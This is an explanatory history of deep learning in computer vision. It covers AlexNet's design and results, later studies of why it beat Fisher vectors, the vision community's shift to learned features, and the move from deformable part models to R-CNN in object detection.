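The filters in layer 1 move four pixels at a time, so their output is about a quarter of the image's width and height. Pooling follows layers 1, 2 and 5 and keeps the largest value in each 3 by 3 block. The blocks start two cells apart, so they overlap. Layers 1 and 2 are also followed by a normalisation step, which reduces a response when other filters respond strongly at the same place. Every layer except the last replaces negative numbers with zero. A formula called softmax turns the last layer's 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

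The convolutional layers contain only about 4% of the roughly 61 million weights. Krizhevsky and colleagues split the network between two graphics processors (GPUs) only because it did not fit into the memory of one. As a result, each filter in convolutional layers 2, 4 and 5 covers only the half of the previous layer's maps that is on its own GPU.

The network had so many weights that it could easily have fitted peculiarities of the training images, even with 1.2 million images. Krizhevsky and colleagues used two main methods to reduce this overfitting, the first of which was dropout. During training, the program set each output of layers 6 and 7 to zero with a probability of one half, so that no unit could rely on particular others being active. At test time, it used all the units and halved their outputs.

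The other remedy was data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. The program cut random 224 by 224 windows out of 256 by 256 images and mirrored some of them, which gives 2,048 versions of each image. It also shifted the colours at random to imitate changes in lighting. The SIFT descriptor's formula cancels changes in brightness and contrast exactly. With AlexNet, people still decided which changes should not matter, but they expressed that decision through the training data, and the resulting invariance is only approximate.

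Krizhevsky and colleagues argued that even ImageNet was too small to specify the recognition task, so a model needed "lots of prior knowledge" to make up for the missing examples. Convolutional networks supplied this knowledge through "strong and mostly correct assumptions about the nature of images". They assume that the same patterns can occur anywhere in an image, which justifies using the same filter everywhere, and that a pixel depends mostly on the pixels near it, which justifies small filters. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected a network without these constraints to be harder to train and, at its theoretical best, only slightly better.

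### The results

The published error rates come from two contests with different test images, and some come from several networks together.

| Test | System | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Contest winner (SIFT and local binary patterns) | 28.2% |
| 2010 | Sánchez and Perronnin, the best published result before AlexNet | 25.7% |
| 2010 | AlexNet | 17.0% |
| 2012 | ISI, the runner-up (several Fisher vector classifiers) | 26.2% |
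| 2012 | One AlexNet | 18.2% |
| 2012 | Average of five such networks | 16.4% |
| 2012 | The same five and two networks pre-trained on extra data | 15.3% |

The 18.2% is the error rate on the validation images, which the organisers supplied for tuning. Krizhevsky and colleagues treat it as a test result because, in their experience, validation and test error rates never differed by more than 0.1 percentage points. The extra data in the last row was the whole autumn 2011 release of ImageNet, with 15 million images in 22,000 categories.

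In the prologue to a 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues write that the network almost halved the error rate. That describes the 15.3% result, 42% below the runner-up's error. With only the supplied training data, the reduction was 37%, and for a single network it was 31%. The 37% figure is the fairest comparison of the two approaches because ISI also combined several classifiers.

ImageNet's organisers later compared the results by category and found AlexNet ahead of ISI on nearly all of them. AlexNet's largest lead was 52 percentage points, on weasels, while ISI's largest was 6 points, on fountains, jigsaw puzzles and chain-link fences. These three have fairly uniform textures, which may suit a method that pools descriptors over the image.

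AlexNet's advantage was less consistent across categories when systems also had to draw a box around the object. Its team still won, with an error of 33.5% against Oxford's 50.0%, but Oxford's HOG-based detectors did better on the 239 categories whose objects were hardest to locate. These objects tend to be small or vary greatly in position. For volleyballs, Oxford's accuracy was 65 points higher.

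Later networks are much more accurate than AlexNet. Krizhevsky and colleagues write in the reprint that better hardware, more layers and other advances had cut the error rate by a further factor of three by 2015, bringing it close to human performance. By the early 2020s, the best networks classified about 90% of ImageNet's images correctly on their first guess, compared with 62.5% for AlexNet on the 2010 test.

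### What produced the gap

AlexNet differed from the Fisher vector systems in so many ways that the contest result alone can't show why it did better. Later comparisons suggest that data augmentation accounts for little of its lead. Depth and patch features trained on labels seem to account for much more, but no experiment discussed here completely separates their effects.

Krizhevsky and colleagues measured several of their own design choices by leaving them out or replacing them.

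| Design choice | Reduction in top-1 error (points) | Reduction in top-5 error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Each middle convolutional layer | About 2 | Not given |
| Twice as many filters in most convolutional layers, on two GPUs | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Averaging over ten crops of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Normalisation between filters | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Random colour shifts in training | Over 1 | Not given |
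| Overlapping pooling | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Top-1 error counts only the first guess. Each of these choices accounts for far less than the 8.7-point gap between AlexNet and the best earlier result on the 2010 test. Krizhevsky and colleagues give no figures for dropout or random cropping, but say that the network overfitted substantially when either was removed. The table also lacks the most interesting comparison, which would replace AlexNet's first layers with fixed SIFT-like filters and keep the later ones.

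### Hardware and data

The GPUs mainly made the experiment possible. AlexNet took five to six days to train on two of them, and Krizhevsky and colleagues write that GPU memory and training time limited its size. The Fisher vector systems also needed a lot of computation. Sánchez and Perronnin needed about three and a half days on a machine with 16 processors for each type of descriptor.

AlexNet replaced negative numbers with zero instead of using the older S-shaped functions, also mostly for speed. In a test on small images, a four-layer network reached a training error of 25% six times faster this way than with an S-shaped function. Krizhevsky and colleagues say that they could not have experimented with such large networks otherwise.

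The 16.4% entry used only the training images that every team received, so extra data cannot explain the main result. Pre-training on the 15 million images and adding a sixth convolutional layer lowered a single network's error from 18.2% to 16.6%. But the approach probably needed a large labelled dataset. Earlier collections had tens of thousands of images, and in the 2017 reprint Krizhevsky and colleagues call ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient".

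Fisher vectors also benefited from more training data if they were long enough. When Sánchez and Perronnin increased their training set from 45,000 to 926,000 Flickr photographs, the score rose by 5.3 points with 256 clusters, but by only 0.6 with 16.

### Adding depth to Fisher vectors

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification*, tested depth by adding a layer to the usual pipeline while keeping the SIFT and colour descriptors. The added layer computes a Fisher vector for each of many small overlapping regions, rather than a single one for the whole image. Linear classifiers trained on the labels reduce each of these vectors to 1,000 scores, one per category. The program then joins the scores for neighbouring regions, compresses them, and uses them as new descriptors to compute a second Fisher vector for the whole image. The final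 classifier uses the Fisher vectors from both levels.

| System on the 2010 test | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Fisher vectors | 23.6% |
| With one added layer | 20.8% |
| AlexNet, without averaging over crops | 18.3% |
| AlexNet, with averaging | 17.0% |
| The team's own copy of AlexNet combined with the deep Fisher network | 14.4% |

The ordinary pipeline was already about two points better than the published result of 2011, so part of AlexNet's lead had come from comparison with weaker Fisher vector pipelines. The added layer then closed about half of the remaining gap to the unaveraged AlexNet result. The Fisher network was also trained without the altered copies of images that AlexNet used.

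This is good evidence that stacking helps even when the first features are hand-designed. It doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the added layer also brought the labels into an earlier stage of the pipeline. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification* asked why the paper didn't test more than two layers, which would have shown whether the gains continued.

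Convolutional networks continued to improve as they got deeper. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, used very small 3 by 3 filters throughout and improved significantly on earlier networks by increasing the depth to between 16 and 19 layers. Their entries came first in localisation and second in classification in the 2014 ImageNet contest.

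### The same data augmentation for both

Altered copies of images can help any classifier, so some of AlexNet's advantage might have come from using them when its rivals did not. In *Return of the Devil in the Details*, Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014) tested this on PASCAL VOC 2007 by giving Fisher vectors and convolutional networks the same crops and mirror images, and training the same kind of linear classifier on both.

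| Mean average precision | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors of SIFT descriptors | 65.4% | 68.0% |
| Convolutional network | 77.0% | 79.9% |

Both methods gained about 3 points, so the gap between them hardly changed. Colour did not explain the gap either. A network trained on greyscale images still reached 77.0% with augmentation, and adding colour descriptors to the augmented Fisher vectors barely changed their results.

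However, the networks had learned their features from ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled images and altered copies of them, while the Fisher vectors used only the much smaller VOC collection. The 12-point difference therefore includes the benefit of a large labelled dataset, and shows that learned features transfer well to a new set of images. We can't tell from it how the two methods would compare if both had only the VOC images.

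The learned features were also far more compact. Chatfield and colleagues retrained a network so that its last layer before the classifier had only 128 units, the same number of values SIFT uses to describe one patch, and it still scored 78.6%. Their best Fisher vector for a whole image had about 84,000 entries. With augmentation, it took about 120 seconds to compute on one processor core, compared with 2.4 seconds for the network's features.

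### Learned features without a spatial layout

A convolutional network can combine features from different parts of an image, such as a wheel at the lower left and a saddle above it. A bag of visual words ignores how features are arranged. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how much this arrangement matters by building networks, called BagNets, that also ignore it.

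A BagNet is a modified ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network from 2015. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of its 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, so that each feature in the last convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the image. A linear classifier scores each patch for every category, and the network averages these scores over all the patches, so rearranging the patches would not change the result. An image of five separate wheels would provide more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

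With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the top-5 error was 19.5%, which Brendel and Bethge describe as AlexNet's level. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, it was 12.4%. Brendel and Bethge put the error of the best earlier bag-of-features models at about 25%. The 17-pixel patches were narrower than the smallest SIFT patches in the deep Fisher network, which were 24 pixels wide in images of similar size. So a system can match AlexNet without combining information across the image if it describes each small patch well enough.

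This suggests that the learned patch features are the most important difference from SIFT, although a BagNet's features are also deep, because each patch passes through many trained layers. A BagNet also benefits from seven years of progress in designing and training networks. Its success shows that a network can reach this accuracy without using spatial layout, though AlexNet itself may have used it.

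Brendel and Bethge go further and suggest that deep networks improved on the older methods mostly through "better fine-tuning rather than by qualitatively different decision strategies". Their strongest evidence concerns VGG-16, a network from Simonyan and Zisserman's work on depth. When they scrambled images to remove the overall shapes but keep the local textures, VGG-16's top-5 accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of these images hard to recognise. Masking experiments also showed little interaction between parts of an image more than 30 pixels apart.

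The suggestion fits later networks less well. In the same masking experiments, deeper and more accurate networks, including ResNets, showed stronger interactions between distant parts of the image and depended less on individual small patches.

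## How vision researchers came to accept learned features

Some months before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, the leading computer vision conference rejected *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (Farabet, Couprie and colleagues, 2012), a paper from Yann LeCun's group at New York University. Scene parsing means labelling every pixel of a photograph with the kind of thing it belongs to, such as road or sky, and the paper did this with features that a network had learned at several scales. A machine learning conference published it in June 2012, and the group's journal article on the same problem, *Learning Hierarchical Features for Scene Labeling*, followed in 2013.

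In the prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton write that a leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave "no insight into how to design a vision system". By their account, most vision researchers at the time believed that a system needed careful manual design, and that no network would ever learn to classify natural images just from labelled examples.

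This account comes from the winning side. Its writers had built the network whose results convinced other vision researchers, and LeCun had once worked in Hinton's laboratory. They reduce the reviewers' objection to one sentence and call what followed an "overdue paradigm shift". They also conclude that learning beats programming on complicated tasks given enough data and computation, a claim that Rich Sutton later extended to AI research as a whole. But they concede to the sceptics that backpropagation had disappointed its supporters in the 1980s, and that deep networks needed far more labelled data and computing power than researchers had then. Anyone who judged networks by their results on photographs before about 2010 had reason to be unimpressed.

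### Reasons for doubt

Neural networks had succeeded early on with small, simple images. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, LeCun's digit readers at one point processed more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States. The same approach did poorly on larger, more complex images, and many researchers left the field. By the 2000s, people joked that having "neural networks" in a paper's title predicted its rejection at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS).

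Networks had little chance to do better on the datasets then available. Caltech 101, a standard collection of the 2000s, had about 9,000 images in 101 categories. A network of AlexNet's size would have had about 6,800 weights for every image, compared with 48 on the ImageNet contest data, so it could easily have memorised the pictures. Networks did well on collections such as the MNIST digits and the tiny photographs of CIFAR, but vision researchers dismissed these as toy problems.

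Because labels were scarce, supporters of neural networks had tried to learn features without them, with little success on the benchmarks that vision researchers cared about. LeCun was still working on this in 2012. *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies* (LeCun, 2012), from the conference where Krizhevsky presented AlexNet, describes several such methods based on sparse auto-encoders, which learn to reproduce their input from a code in which few units are active.

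Another worry was that training might get stuck. Backpropagation lowers the loss in small steps, so it can end at a local minimum, where every small change makes the loss worse although a much better setting exists elsewhere. For example, suppose that a network has a single weight w and that its loss is

3w⁴ + 4w³ − 12w² + 32.

This curve has two dips, one at w = −2, where the loss is 0, and one at w = 1, where the loss is 27. The slope of the curve is 12w(w − 1)(w + 2), which is negative between 0 and 1 and positive above 1. A program that starts with any positive weight and takes small enough steps will therefore end at 1 and never reach the perfect setting at −2.

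The loss of a support vector machine has no local minima other than the global minimum. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe training neural networks in this period as "art-like fiddling" that took several attempts.

Many vision researchers also wanted a method that explained something about vision. Lowe could show why a change of contrast leaves a SIFT descriptor unchanged and give a reason for most of the method's steps. Nobody could explain the weights of a trained network in this way. In Computer Vision News (2018), the vision researcher Roy Davies recalls that networks in the 1990s were unreliable and that people didn't know how they worked. Statistical methods could do the same things, so researchers gradually went back to conventional algorithms.

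### Florence, October 2012

Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher at Berkeley and one of the sceptics, told Hinton that convincing the vision community would take results on the real-world datasets it used. ImageNet made such a test possible, although few people had seen the need for the dataset. According to Understanding AI, a mentor told Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, that she had taken the idea "way too far", and a vision conference gave ImageNet only a poster in 2009.

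Krizhevsky presented AlexNet's result to a packed room at a workshop of the European Conference on Computer Vision in Florence. *La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of neural networks, opens with one vision researcher's memory of the session. By this researcher's account, leading figures in computer vision protested that the method would not work for other kinds of object recognition. Someone asked whether the model was invariant when the image moved. Krizhevsky did not understand the question, so LeCun answered it. Li then asked LeCun whether these models differed fundamentally from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun replied that they were exactly the same.

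One researcher recalled in an interview that the audience was stunned, because the result discarded ten years of intelligence, tuning and sophistication. The interview took place more than five years after the event, and the researcher exaggerates freely in it, for instance by saying that AlexNet had 100 million parameters when it had 60 million.

Malik was in the room too. People were impressed, but they argued about how much the result proved. They asked whether success in classifying whole images would extend to tasks such as finding objects within them, whether other groups could repeat the result, and why the minima that training found should be good ones.

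Sceptics and believers then ran their own experiments. Within a year or two, R-CNN, a detector built on AlexNet's architecture, had produced the best detection results on PASCAL VOC, and students and company engineers had learned to train such networks reliably. By 2014, nearly all the entries to the ImageNet contest were deep networks (Dotan and Milli, 2019, *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*). Theorists still had no convincing answer to the question about minima in 2017, but by then experience had made it less pressing.

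### The priority dispute

In their 2015 review *Deep Learning*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that vision and machine learning researchers had largely abandoned convolutional networks until the 2012 contest. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group in Switzerland had been training networks on GPUs for several years, responded within weeks with *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* (2015), which calls the statement misleading and lists earlier successes.

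In 2010 Schmidhuber's group set a record on MNIST with a plain network trained by backpropagation on a GPU. In 2011 its convolutional networks won a traffic sign recognition contest, doing twice as well as people and three times as well as the nearest rival program, which LeCun had co-authored. In 2012 similar systems won contests in outlining neurons in microscope images and in finding dividing cells in breast cancer tissue. Schmidhuber describes AlexNet as "very similar" to the 2011 system. He also credits work outside his group, including the convolutional networks that won three video contests in 2009 and the first use of GPUs for neural networks, by Oh and Jung in 2004.

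The dates support Schmidhuber's claim. Dotan and Milli count four vision contests that his group won between 15 May 2011 and 20 September 2012, a period that ended ten days before the ImageNet contest. Other researchers also acknowledged the group's work at the time. Krizhevsky and colleagues compared AlexNet's split across two GPUs with a design by Dan Cireşan, a member of the group. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) opens with Cireşan's record results on two image collections, then discusses AlexNet.

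However, being first is different from persuading other researchers, as Schmidhuber himself acknowledges. He asks that inventors and popularisers each get credit for what they did. His list shows that AlexNet was not the first success of its kind. It also makes the sceptics' doubts harder to explain, since strong results had been available for more than a year.

Dotan and Milli argue that ImageNet's size partly explains why it had an effect that earlier contests did not. The 2010 contest had 1,000 classes and 1,461,406 images, while PASCAL VOC in the same year had 20 classes and 19,737 images. Success at this scale made researchers hope that the method would generalise. A traffic-sign contest could hardly raise the same hope, because traffic signs are flat, rigid and designed to be easy to tell apart, and a network that classifies them well might still fail on animals.

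Dotan and Milli also argue that the contest changed the standard for comparing methods as well as their ranking. If one method does better with few examples and another with many, the winner depends on how much data the test supplies, and people committed to different methods will disagree about the right amount. When researchers accepted ImageNet as decisive, they also accepted that progress should be judged where data and computing power are plentiful, the conditions that suit deep networks.

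The sceptics are right that the ImageNet result doesn't show networks to be better at every amount of data, but nobody had designed the test to favour networks. Li's team had hardly been thinking of them when it chose ImageNet's size, and hand-designed features won the first two contests. In those two years ImageNet was also only a "taster" alongside PASCAL VOC, which was better established. R-CNN's success on PASCAL VOC was therefore important in changing the sceptics' minds, because they had long trusted that dataset.

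### Did the hardware decide?

GPUs suit neural networks because most of their computation consists of small, independent sums. In AlexNet's first layer, 96 filters at 55 by 55 positions give 290,400 outputs, each a sum of 363 products. An ordinary processor calculates these largely in sequence, while a GPU calculates many at once. Each of AlexNet's two GPUs had 512 execution units, and Understanding AI reports a speedup of hundreds of times. Even if the speedup were only 100 times, the five or six days of training would have taken at least 500 days on an ordinary processor.

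Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, uses the title phrase for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example of an idea that lost this lottery for decades is deep networks. Researchers had combined convolution with backpropagation by 1989, but ordinary processors spent too much time moving numbers to and from memory. Several groups built specialised machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but most of these suited logic programs better than networks, and the chips made for networks had too few buyers to pay for their development. Graphics processors (GPUs), designed for video games, eventually solved the problem. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

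A lack of computing power can delay a good idea for a long time, as Hooker argues. LeCun's basic design achieved little on photographs in the 1990s but won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Hooker mistakenly dates the first jump in ImageNet results to 2011, when no deep network entered, but the error doesn't affect her argument. Labeled data were also scarce. Li's group calculated that students would need more than 18 years to label ImageNet, and finished in two only because it could hire workers through Mechanical Turk.

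The history is weaker evidence that networks won for reasons other than merit. Showing this would require a rival that could have matched AlexNet on different hardware, and Hooker admits that such alternatives are hard to assess. Her nearest example from vision is capsule networks, designed in 2017 to correct weaknesses of convolutional networks such as their lack of invariance to rotation. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs, so it is hard to find out how good they could become. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the argument to transformers, which now benefit from chips built for them as convolutional networks once benefited from GPUs.

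### Counting the papers

Cardon and colleagues used publication records to date the return of neural networks, as did Koch and Peterson, but the two dates are almost twenty years apart. In February 2018, Cardon and colleagues searched the Web of Science, an index of academic publications. They collected 106,278 publications on neural networks and 65,522 on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules and symbols, and compared the two groups' citations over time. Symbolic AI dominated from the early 1960s until neural networks clearly overtook it in the mid-1990s.

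That was about when vision researchers were giving up on networks. Both can be true, because the citation study shows networks overtaking expert systems, while their main rival in vision was by then a statistical classifier working on hand-designed features. Cardon and colleagues interviewed three French computer scientists who took part in the revival, and this evidence is closer to the events in vision. They conclude that networks returned partly because their supporters had spent years changing the machines, the data and the goals by which people judged success, and not simply because one scientific model proved more valid than another.

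Koch and Peterson analysed 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018, including the three main vision conferences. They searched for terms belonging to five approaches to AI and used a statistical model to find when the publication rate for each changed. Papers on deep learning surged in 2013, the year after the Florence workshop. The rates for the other approaches stayed about level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. These counts confirm how sudden the change was, but they can't show why researchers switched. They also cover AI as a whole, so they don't trace the decline of SIFT or HOG.

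Koch and Peterson draw on archives and 45 interviews to explain the change. They trace the field's way of settling arguments to DARPA, the US defence research agency, which in the mid-1980s wanted proof that its money was producing results in speech recognition. DARPA compared programs by their accuracy on recordings not used to develop them. In 1987 a statistical model narrowly beat a program built on hand-written rules, and the next year it won decisively. The practice spread to vision, and over time getting the best score on a shared test came to matter more for publication than proposing a new theory.

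Koch and Peterson argue that this reliance on benchmarks later narrowed research. Once bigger networks reliably scored better, the safest way to publish was to make small improvements to the best existing network. Google and Facebook had the most data and computing power, and little reason to explore other approaches. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a related preprint, adds that benchmarks and deep networks reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which favoured deep networks, and because the networks were hard to understand, researchers had little else to judge them by.

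### Evidence and resources

Koch and Peterson conclude that deep learning took over "not because of any major intellectual advancement" but because it benefited uniquely from large datasets and faster computers. They are largely right about the lack of a major intellectual advance, since AlexNet's design was close to LeCun's networks of the 1990s. But the ability to turn more data and computation into better accuracy is a merit of the method. Fisher vectors had the same 1.2 million training images in 2012, but their results were levelling off.

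Resources explain why convincing evidence appeared in 2012 rather than 1992, but they do less to explain why the sceptics accepted it. Malik had said beforehand what kind of result would count, and when it came, he and others checked whether it held for other tasks. Company money arrived during the same period. Within months of the contest, Google bought the firm that Hinton and his students had formed for $44 million, and Facebook hired LeCun in 2013. The money probably made the change faster and more complete, but it can't explain the reaction in Florence. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and doubts that the field would have embraced it nearly so soon without ImageNet.

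Benchmarks can mislead. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should value ideas above scores, cites evidence that a method's lead often depends on the choice of test set, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported gain. These are good reasons to distrust a lead of half a point, but AlexNet's lead was about ten points, and other groups soon had similar success with other networks and on other datasets.

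The conference had rejected LeCun's paper for lacking insight, and that objection never got the same kind of answer. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received an award at a leading machine learning conference for older work on support vector machines. Koch and Peterson recount that Rahimi and Recht compared deep learning to alchemy in their speech, because researchers trained networks by trial and error without understanding why the networks worked. LeCun was furious, but instead of claiming that the theory existed, he said that ignoring methods that work better because nobody can yet explain them is like looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere.

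## Object detection: from HOG and deformable parts to learned detectors

The sceptics in Florence had asked whether AlexNet's success would extend to detection, the task of finding every object of a given kind in a picture and drawing a box around each one. The standard detector at the time was the deformable part model, a flexible template applied to HOG features. People had designed its features and layout, but training on labelled examples had already set most of its weights.

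### The deformable part model

The pedestrian detector of Dalal and Triggs moved a single rigid template, or filter, over the HOG features at every position and scale, and reported a person wherever the weighted sum of the features was high enough. A rigid template works less well for objects that change shape, so Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues added movable parts in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*. Their model has a coarse root filter that covers the whole object, and part filters that cover smaller areas at twice the resolution. For a face, the root filter could capture the outline and the part filters the eyes, nose and mouth. Each part has an anchor, its ideal place relative to the root, and the model subtracts a penalty from the score if the part is somewhere else.

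The score for one placement of the root and parts is

score = Σ Fᵢ · φ(pᵢ) − Σ dᵢ · (dx, dy, dx², dy²) + b.

The first sum covers the root and all the parts. Fᵢ is a filter, and φ(pᵢ) is the HOG features underneath it. The second sum covers only the parts. dx and dy are a part's distances from its anchor, and the four numbers in dᵢ determine how fast the penalty grows. The constant b makes the scores of different models comparable.

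Felzenszwalb and colleagues started training with d = (0, 0, 0.1, 0.1), so a part's penalty was a tenth of its squared distance from the anchor. Suppose a model for people has these penalties and two parts, the head and the feet. At some position the root filter scores 2.0, and b is −0.5.

| Part | Place | Filter score | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | At its anchor | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
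| Head | 1 cell right, 2 cells up | 1.5 | 0.1 × (1 + 4) = 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Feet | At their anchor | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Feet | 3 cells left | 1.4 | 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 | 0.5 |

Moving the head from its anchor raises the score, but moving the feet does not, so the best total is 2.0 + 1.0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 3.3. A rigid template with both parts at their anchors would score 2.6. The program can place each part separately because no term in the formula links one part to another.

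A deformable part model of a bicycle seen from the side cannot match a front view just by moving its parts. Felzenszwalb and colleagues therefore trained two models for each class and used whichever scored higher.

### Training with hidden part positions

The training images had boxes around whole objects, but nobody had marked the parts. Felzenszwalb and colleagues treated the part positions as latent, or hidden, variables and called their method a latent SVM. It minimises

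½‖β‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y · f(x)),

where β is the list of all the model's weights, C is a constant, and f(x) is the score of example x with its parts in the best places. The label y is 1 for an object and −1 for background. An object that scores 3 adds nothing to the sum, while one that scores 0.4 adds 0.6.

Training alternates between two steps. With the weights fixed, the program finds the best placement of the parts on every labelled object. With those placements fixed, it then finds better weights. This second step is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global one. The full procedure can still settle in a poor local minimum, so the result depends on the starting point. Felzenszwalb and colleagues first trained the root filters alone, then placed six parts where the root's positive weights were largest.

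A single photograph can supply about 100,000 background windows, so the program trains on those the current model gets wrong or nearly wrong, and searches for new ones as the model improves.

Discriminative training set the root filters, the part filters and the penalties, but it could not change the HOG features, the number of parts or the quadratic form of the penalties.

### Scoring a detector

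A detector returns boxes with scores. The PASCAL VOC contest counts a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than half the area the two cover together. A box of the right size therefore fails if it is shifted sideways by a third of its width. A second box around the same object counts as an error.

Precision is the share of returned boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of objects found. Average precision is the precision averaged over different levels of recall. Suppose the test images contain two dogs, and a detector's three highest-scoring boxes are right, wrong and right. It finds the first dog at a precision of 100% and the second at 67%, so its average precision is about 83%. Mean average precision is the mean of the average precisions for all classes.

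On the 2006 contest's images of people, adding parts to a single root filter raised average precision from 24% to 38%.

### R-CNN

Girshick, Donahue and colleagues took up the question from Florence in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*. Jitendra Malik, who had been one of the sceptics, was a co-author. Their detector, R-CNN, starts with selective search, a hand-designed method that groups similar neighbouring areas of an image into about 2,000 regions that might contain an object. It stretches or squeezes each region to 227 by 227 pixels and passes it through a network with AlexNet's architecture, which produces 4,096 features. A linear support vector machine for each class then scores the region. R-CNN removes duplicate boxes and uses a regression to correct the position of the rest.

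| System on PASCAL VOC 2010 | Where it looks | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable part model | Windows at every position and scale | 33.4% |
| Visual words | Selective search regions | 35.1% |
| R-CNN without the box correction | Selective search regions | 50.2% |
| R-CNN | Selective search regions | 53.7% |

The visual-words system is the most useful comparison because it proposed regions with the same method as R-CNN, so better proposals cannot explain R-CNN's lead. It described each region with about 360,000 numbers, using SIFT and two colour versions of it, and its classifier was more elaborate than R-CNN's linear one. This leaves the features as the main difference.

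The box correction accounts for 3.5 points of the 18.6-point gap, so 15.1 is a fairer estimate of the benefit of the learned features. Regionlets, the best rival without a neural network, also used selective search and reached 39.7%, which reduces the lead to 10.5 points.

The comparison does not control for training data. Girshick and colleagues first trained R-CNN's network to classify labelled images from ImageNet, then continued training it on regions from PASCAL VOC. On VOC 2007, the network reached 46.2% without the second stage and 54.2% with it, against 33.7% for deformable parts. Features trained only to classify whole images were therefore much better for detection than HOG.

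R-CNN also depended on numbers its designers chose. When training the classifiers, they treated a region as background if its overlap with an object was below 0.3. Raising this limit to 0.5, the value the visual-words system used, lowered the result by 5 points.

### A part model is a convolutional network

R-CNN discarded the part model along with HOG, so its success doesn't show which of the two had been limiting detection performance. Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014) separated them in *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*. They first showed that any deformable part model is equivalent to a convolutional network, by writing each step of its detection algorithm as a layer.

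The first layer applies the root filter and the part filters to the feature map by ordinary convolution, which gives one score map per filter.

The second layer lets the parts move. For each position p, it looks for the position q with the best score f(q) after subtracting the penalty d for the distance between them:

D(p) = max over q of [f(q) − d(p − q)].

This operation is called a distance transform. Max-pooling is the special case in which the penalty is zero within a fixed window and infinite outside it. For example, suppose a part filter gives the scores 1, 5, 2, 0 along a row.

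| Penalty for moving r cells | Output |
|---|---|
| r² | 4 5 4 1 |
| Zero up to one cell, infinite beyond | 5 5 5 2 |

The second row of the table is max-pooling with a three-cell window centred on each position in turn. In ordinary max-pooling, the designer fixes the size of the window, whereas a part model learns how far each part may move because training sets how steeply the penalty rises.

The third layer adds the root and part scores at the right offsets. It is another convolution, whose filter has a single 1 for each part, at the part's anchor, and zeros elsewhere. The last layer takes the highest score among the models for different views.

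The equivalence is exact because a part model finds its best placement in a fixed number of steps. It doesn't extend to models whose parts constrain each other in loops, since these need repeated approximate calculations. Mahendran and Vedaldi showed that HOG can also be written as a network, so a HOG-based part model is a convolutional network from pixels to scores, with fixed weights in its lower layers and mostly trained ones above.

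### Replacing HOG and keeping the parts

Once the part model was a network, Girshick and colleagues could give it features other than HOG. Their DeepPyramid detector used the output of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, computed at seven image sizes. They left these features unchanged after ImageNet training and trained the part model on them as a latent SVM.

Wan, Eigen and Fergus (2014) independently built a similar system and also trained all its stages together (*End-to-End Integration of a Convolutional Network…*). Both groups tested their systems on PASCAL VOC 2007 with and without parts.

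| Features | Group | Root filters only | With parts | Gain from parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOG | Girshick and colleagues | 25.2% | 33.7% | 8.5 |
| Learned, then kept fixed | Girshick and colleagues | 43.3% | 44.4% | 1.1 |
| HOG | Wan and colleagues | 22.8% | 30.7% | 7.9 |
| Learned, then kept fixed | Wan and colleagues | 38.7% | 40.8% | 2.1 |
| Learned and trained with the detector | Wan and colleagues | 43.1% | 46.5% | 3.4 |

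Replacing HOG while keeping the parts raised the result by 10 to 11 points in both studies. The figures from Wan and colleagues are cleaner evidence because their first four results all came from the same training procedure. Girshick and colleagues changed the procedure for the learned features by also using badly placed boxes as examples of background. Without that change, their best version's result fell by 6.3 points.

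Parts helped much less once the features were learned. Girshick and colleagues suggest that filters in the fifth layer already act as parts. One responds to faces, for example, and another to cats' heads. To test this, they removed the explicit parts and applied 3 by 3 max-pooling to the learned features, which allowed the features to shift slightly. This simpler model scored 45.2%, more than the version with eight parts.

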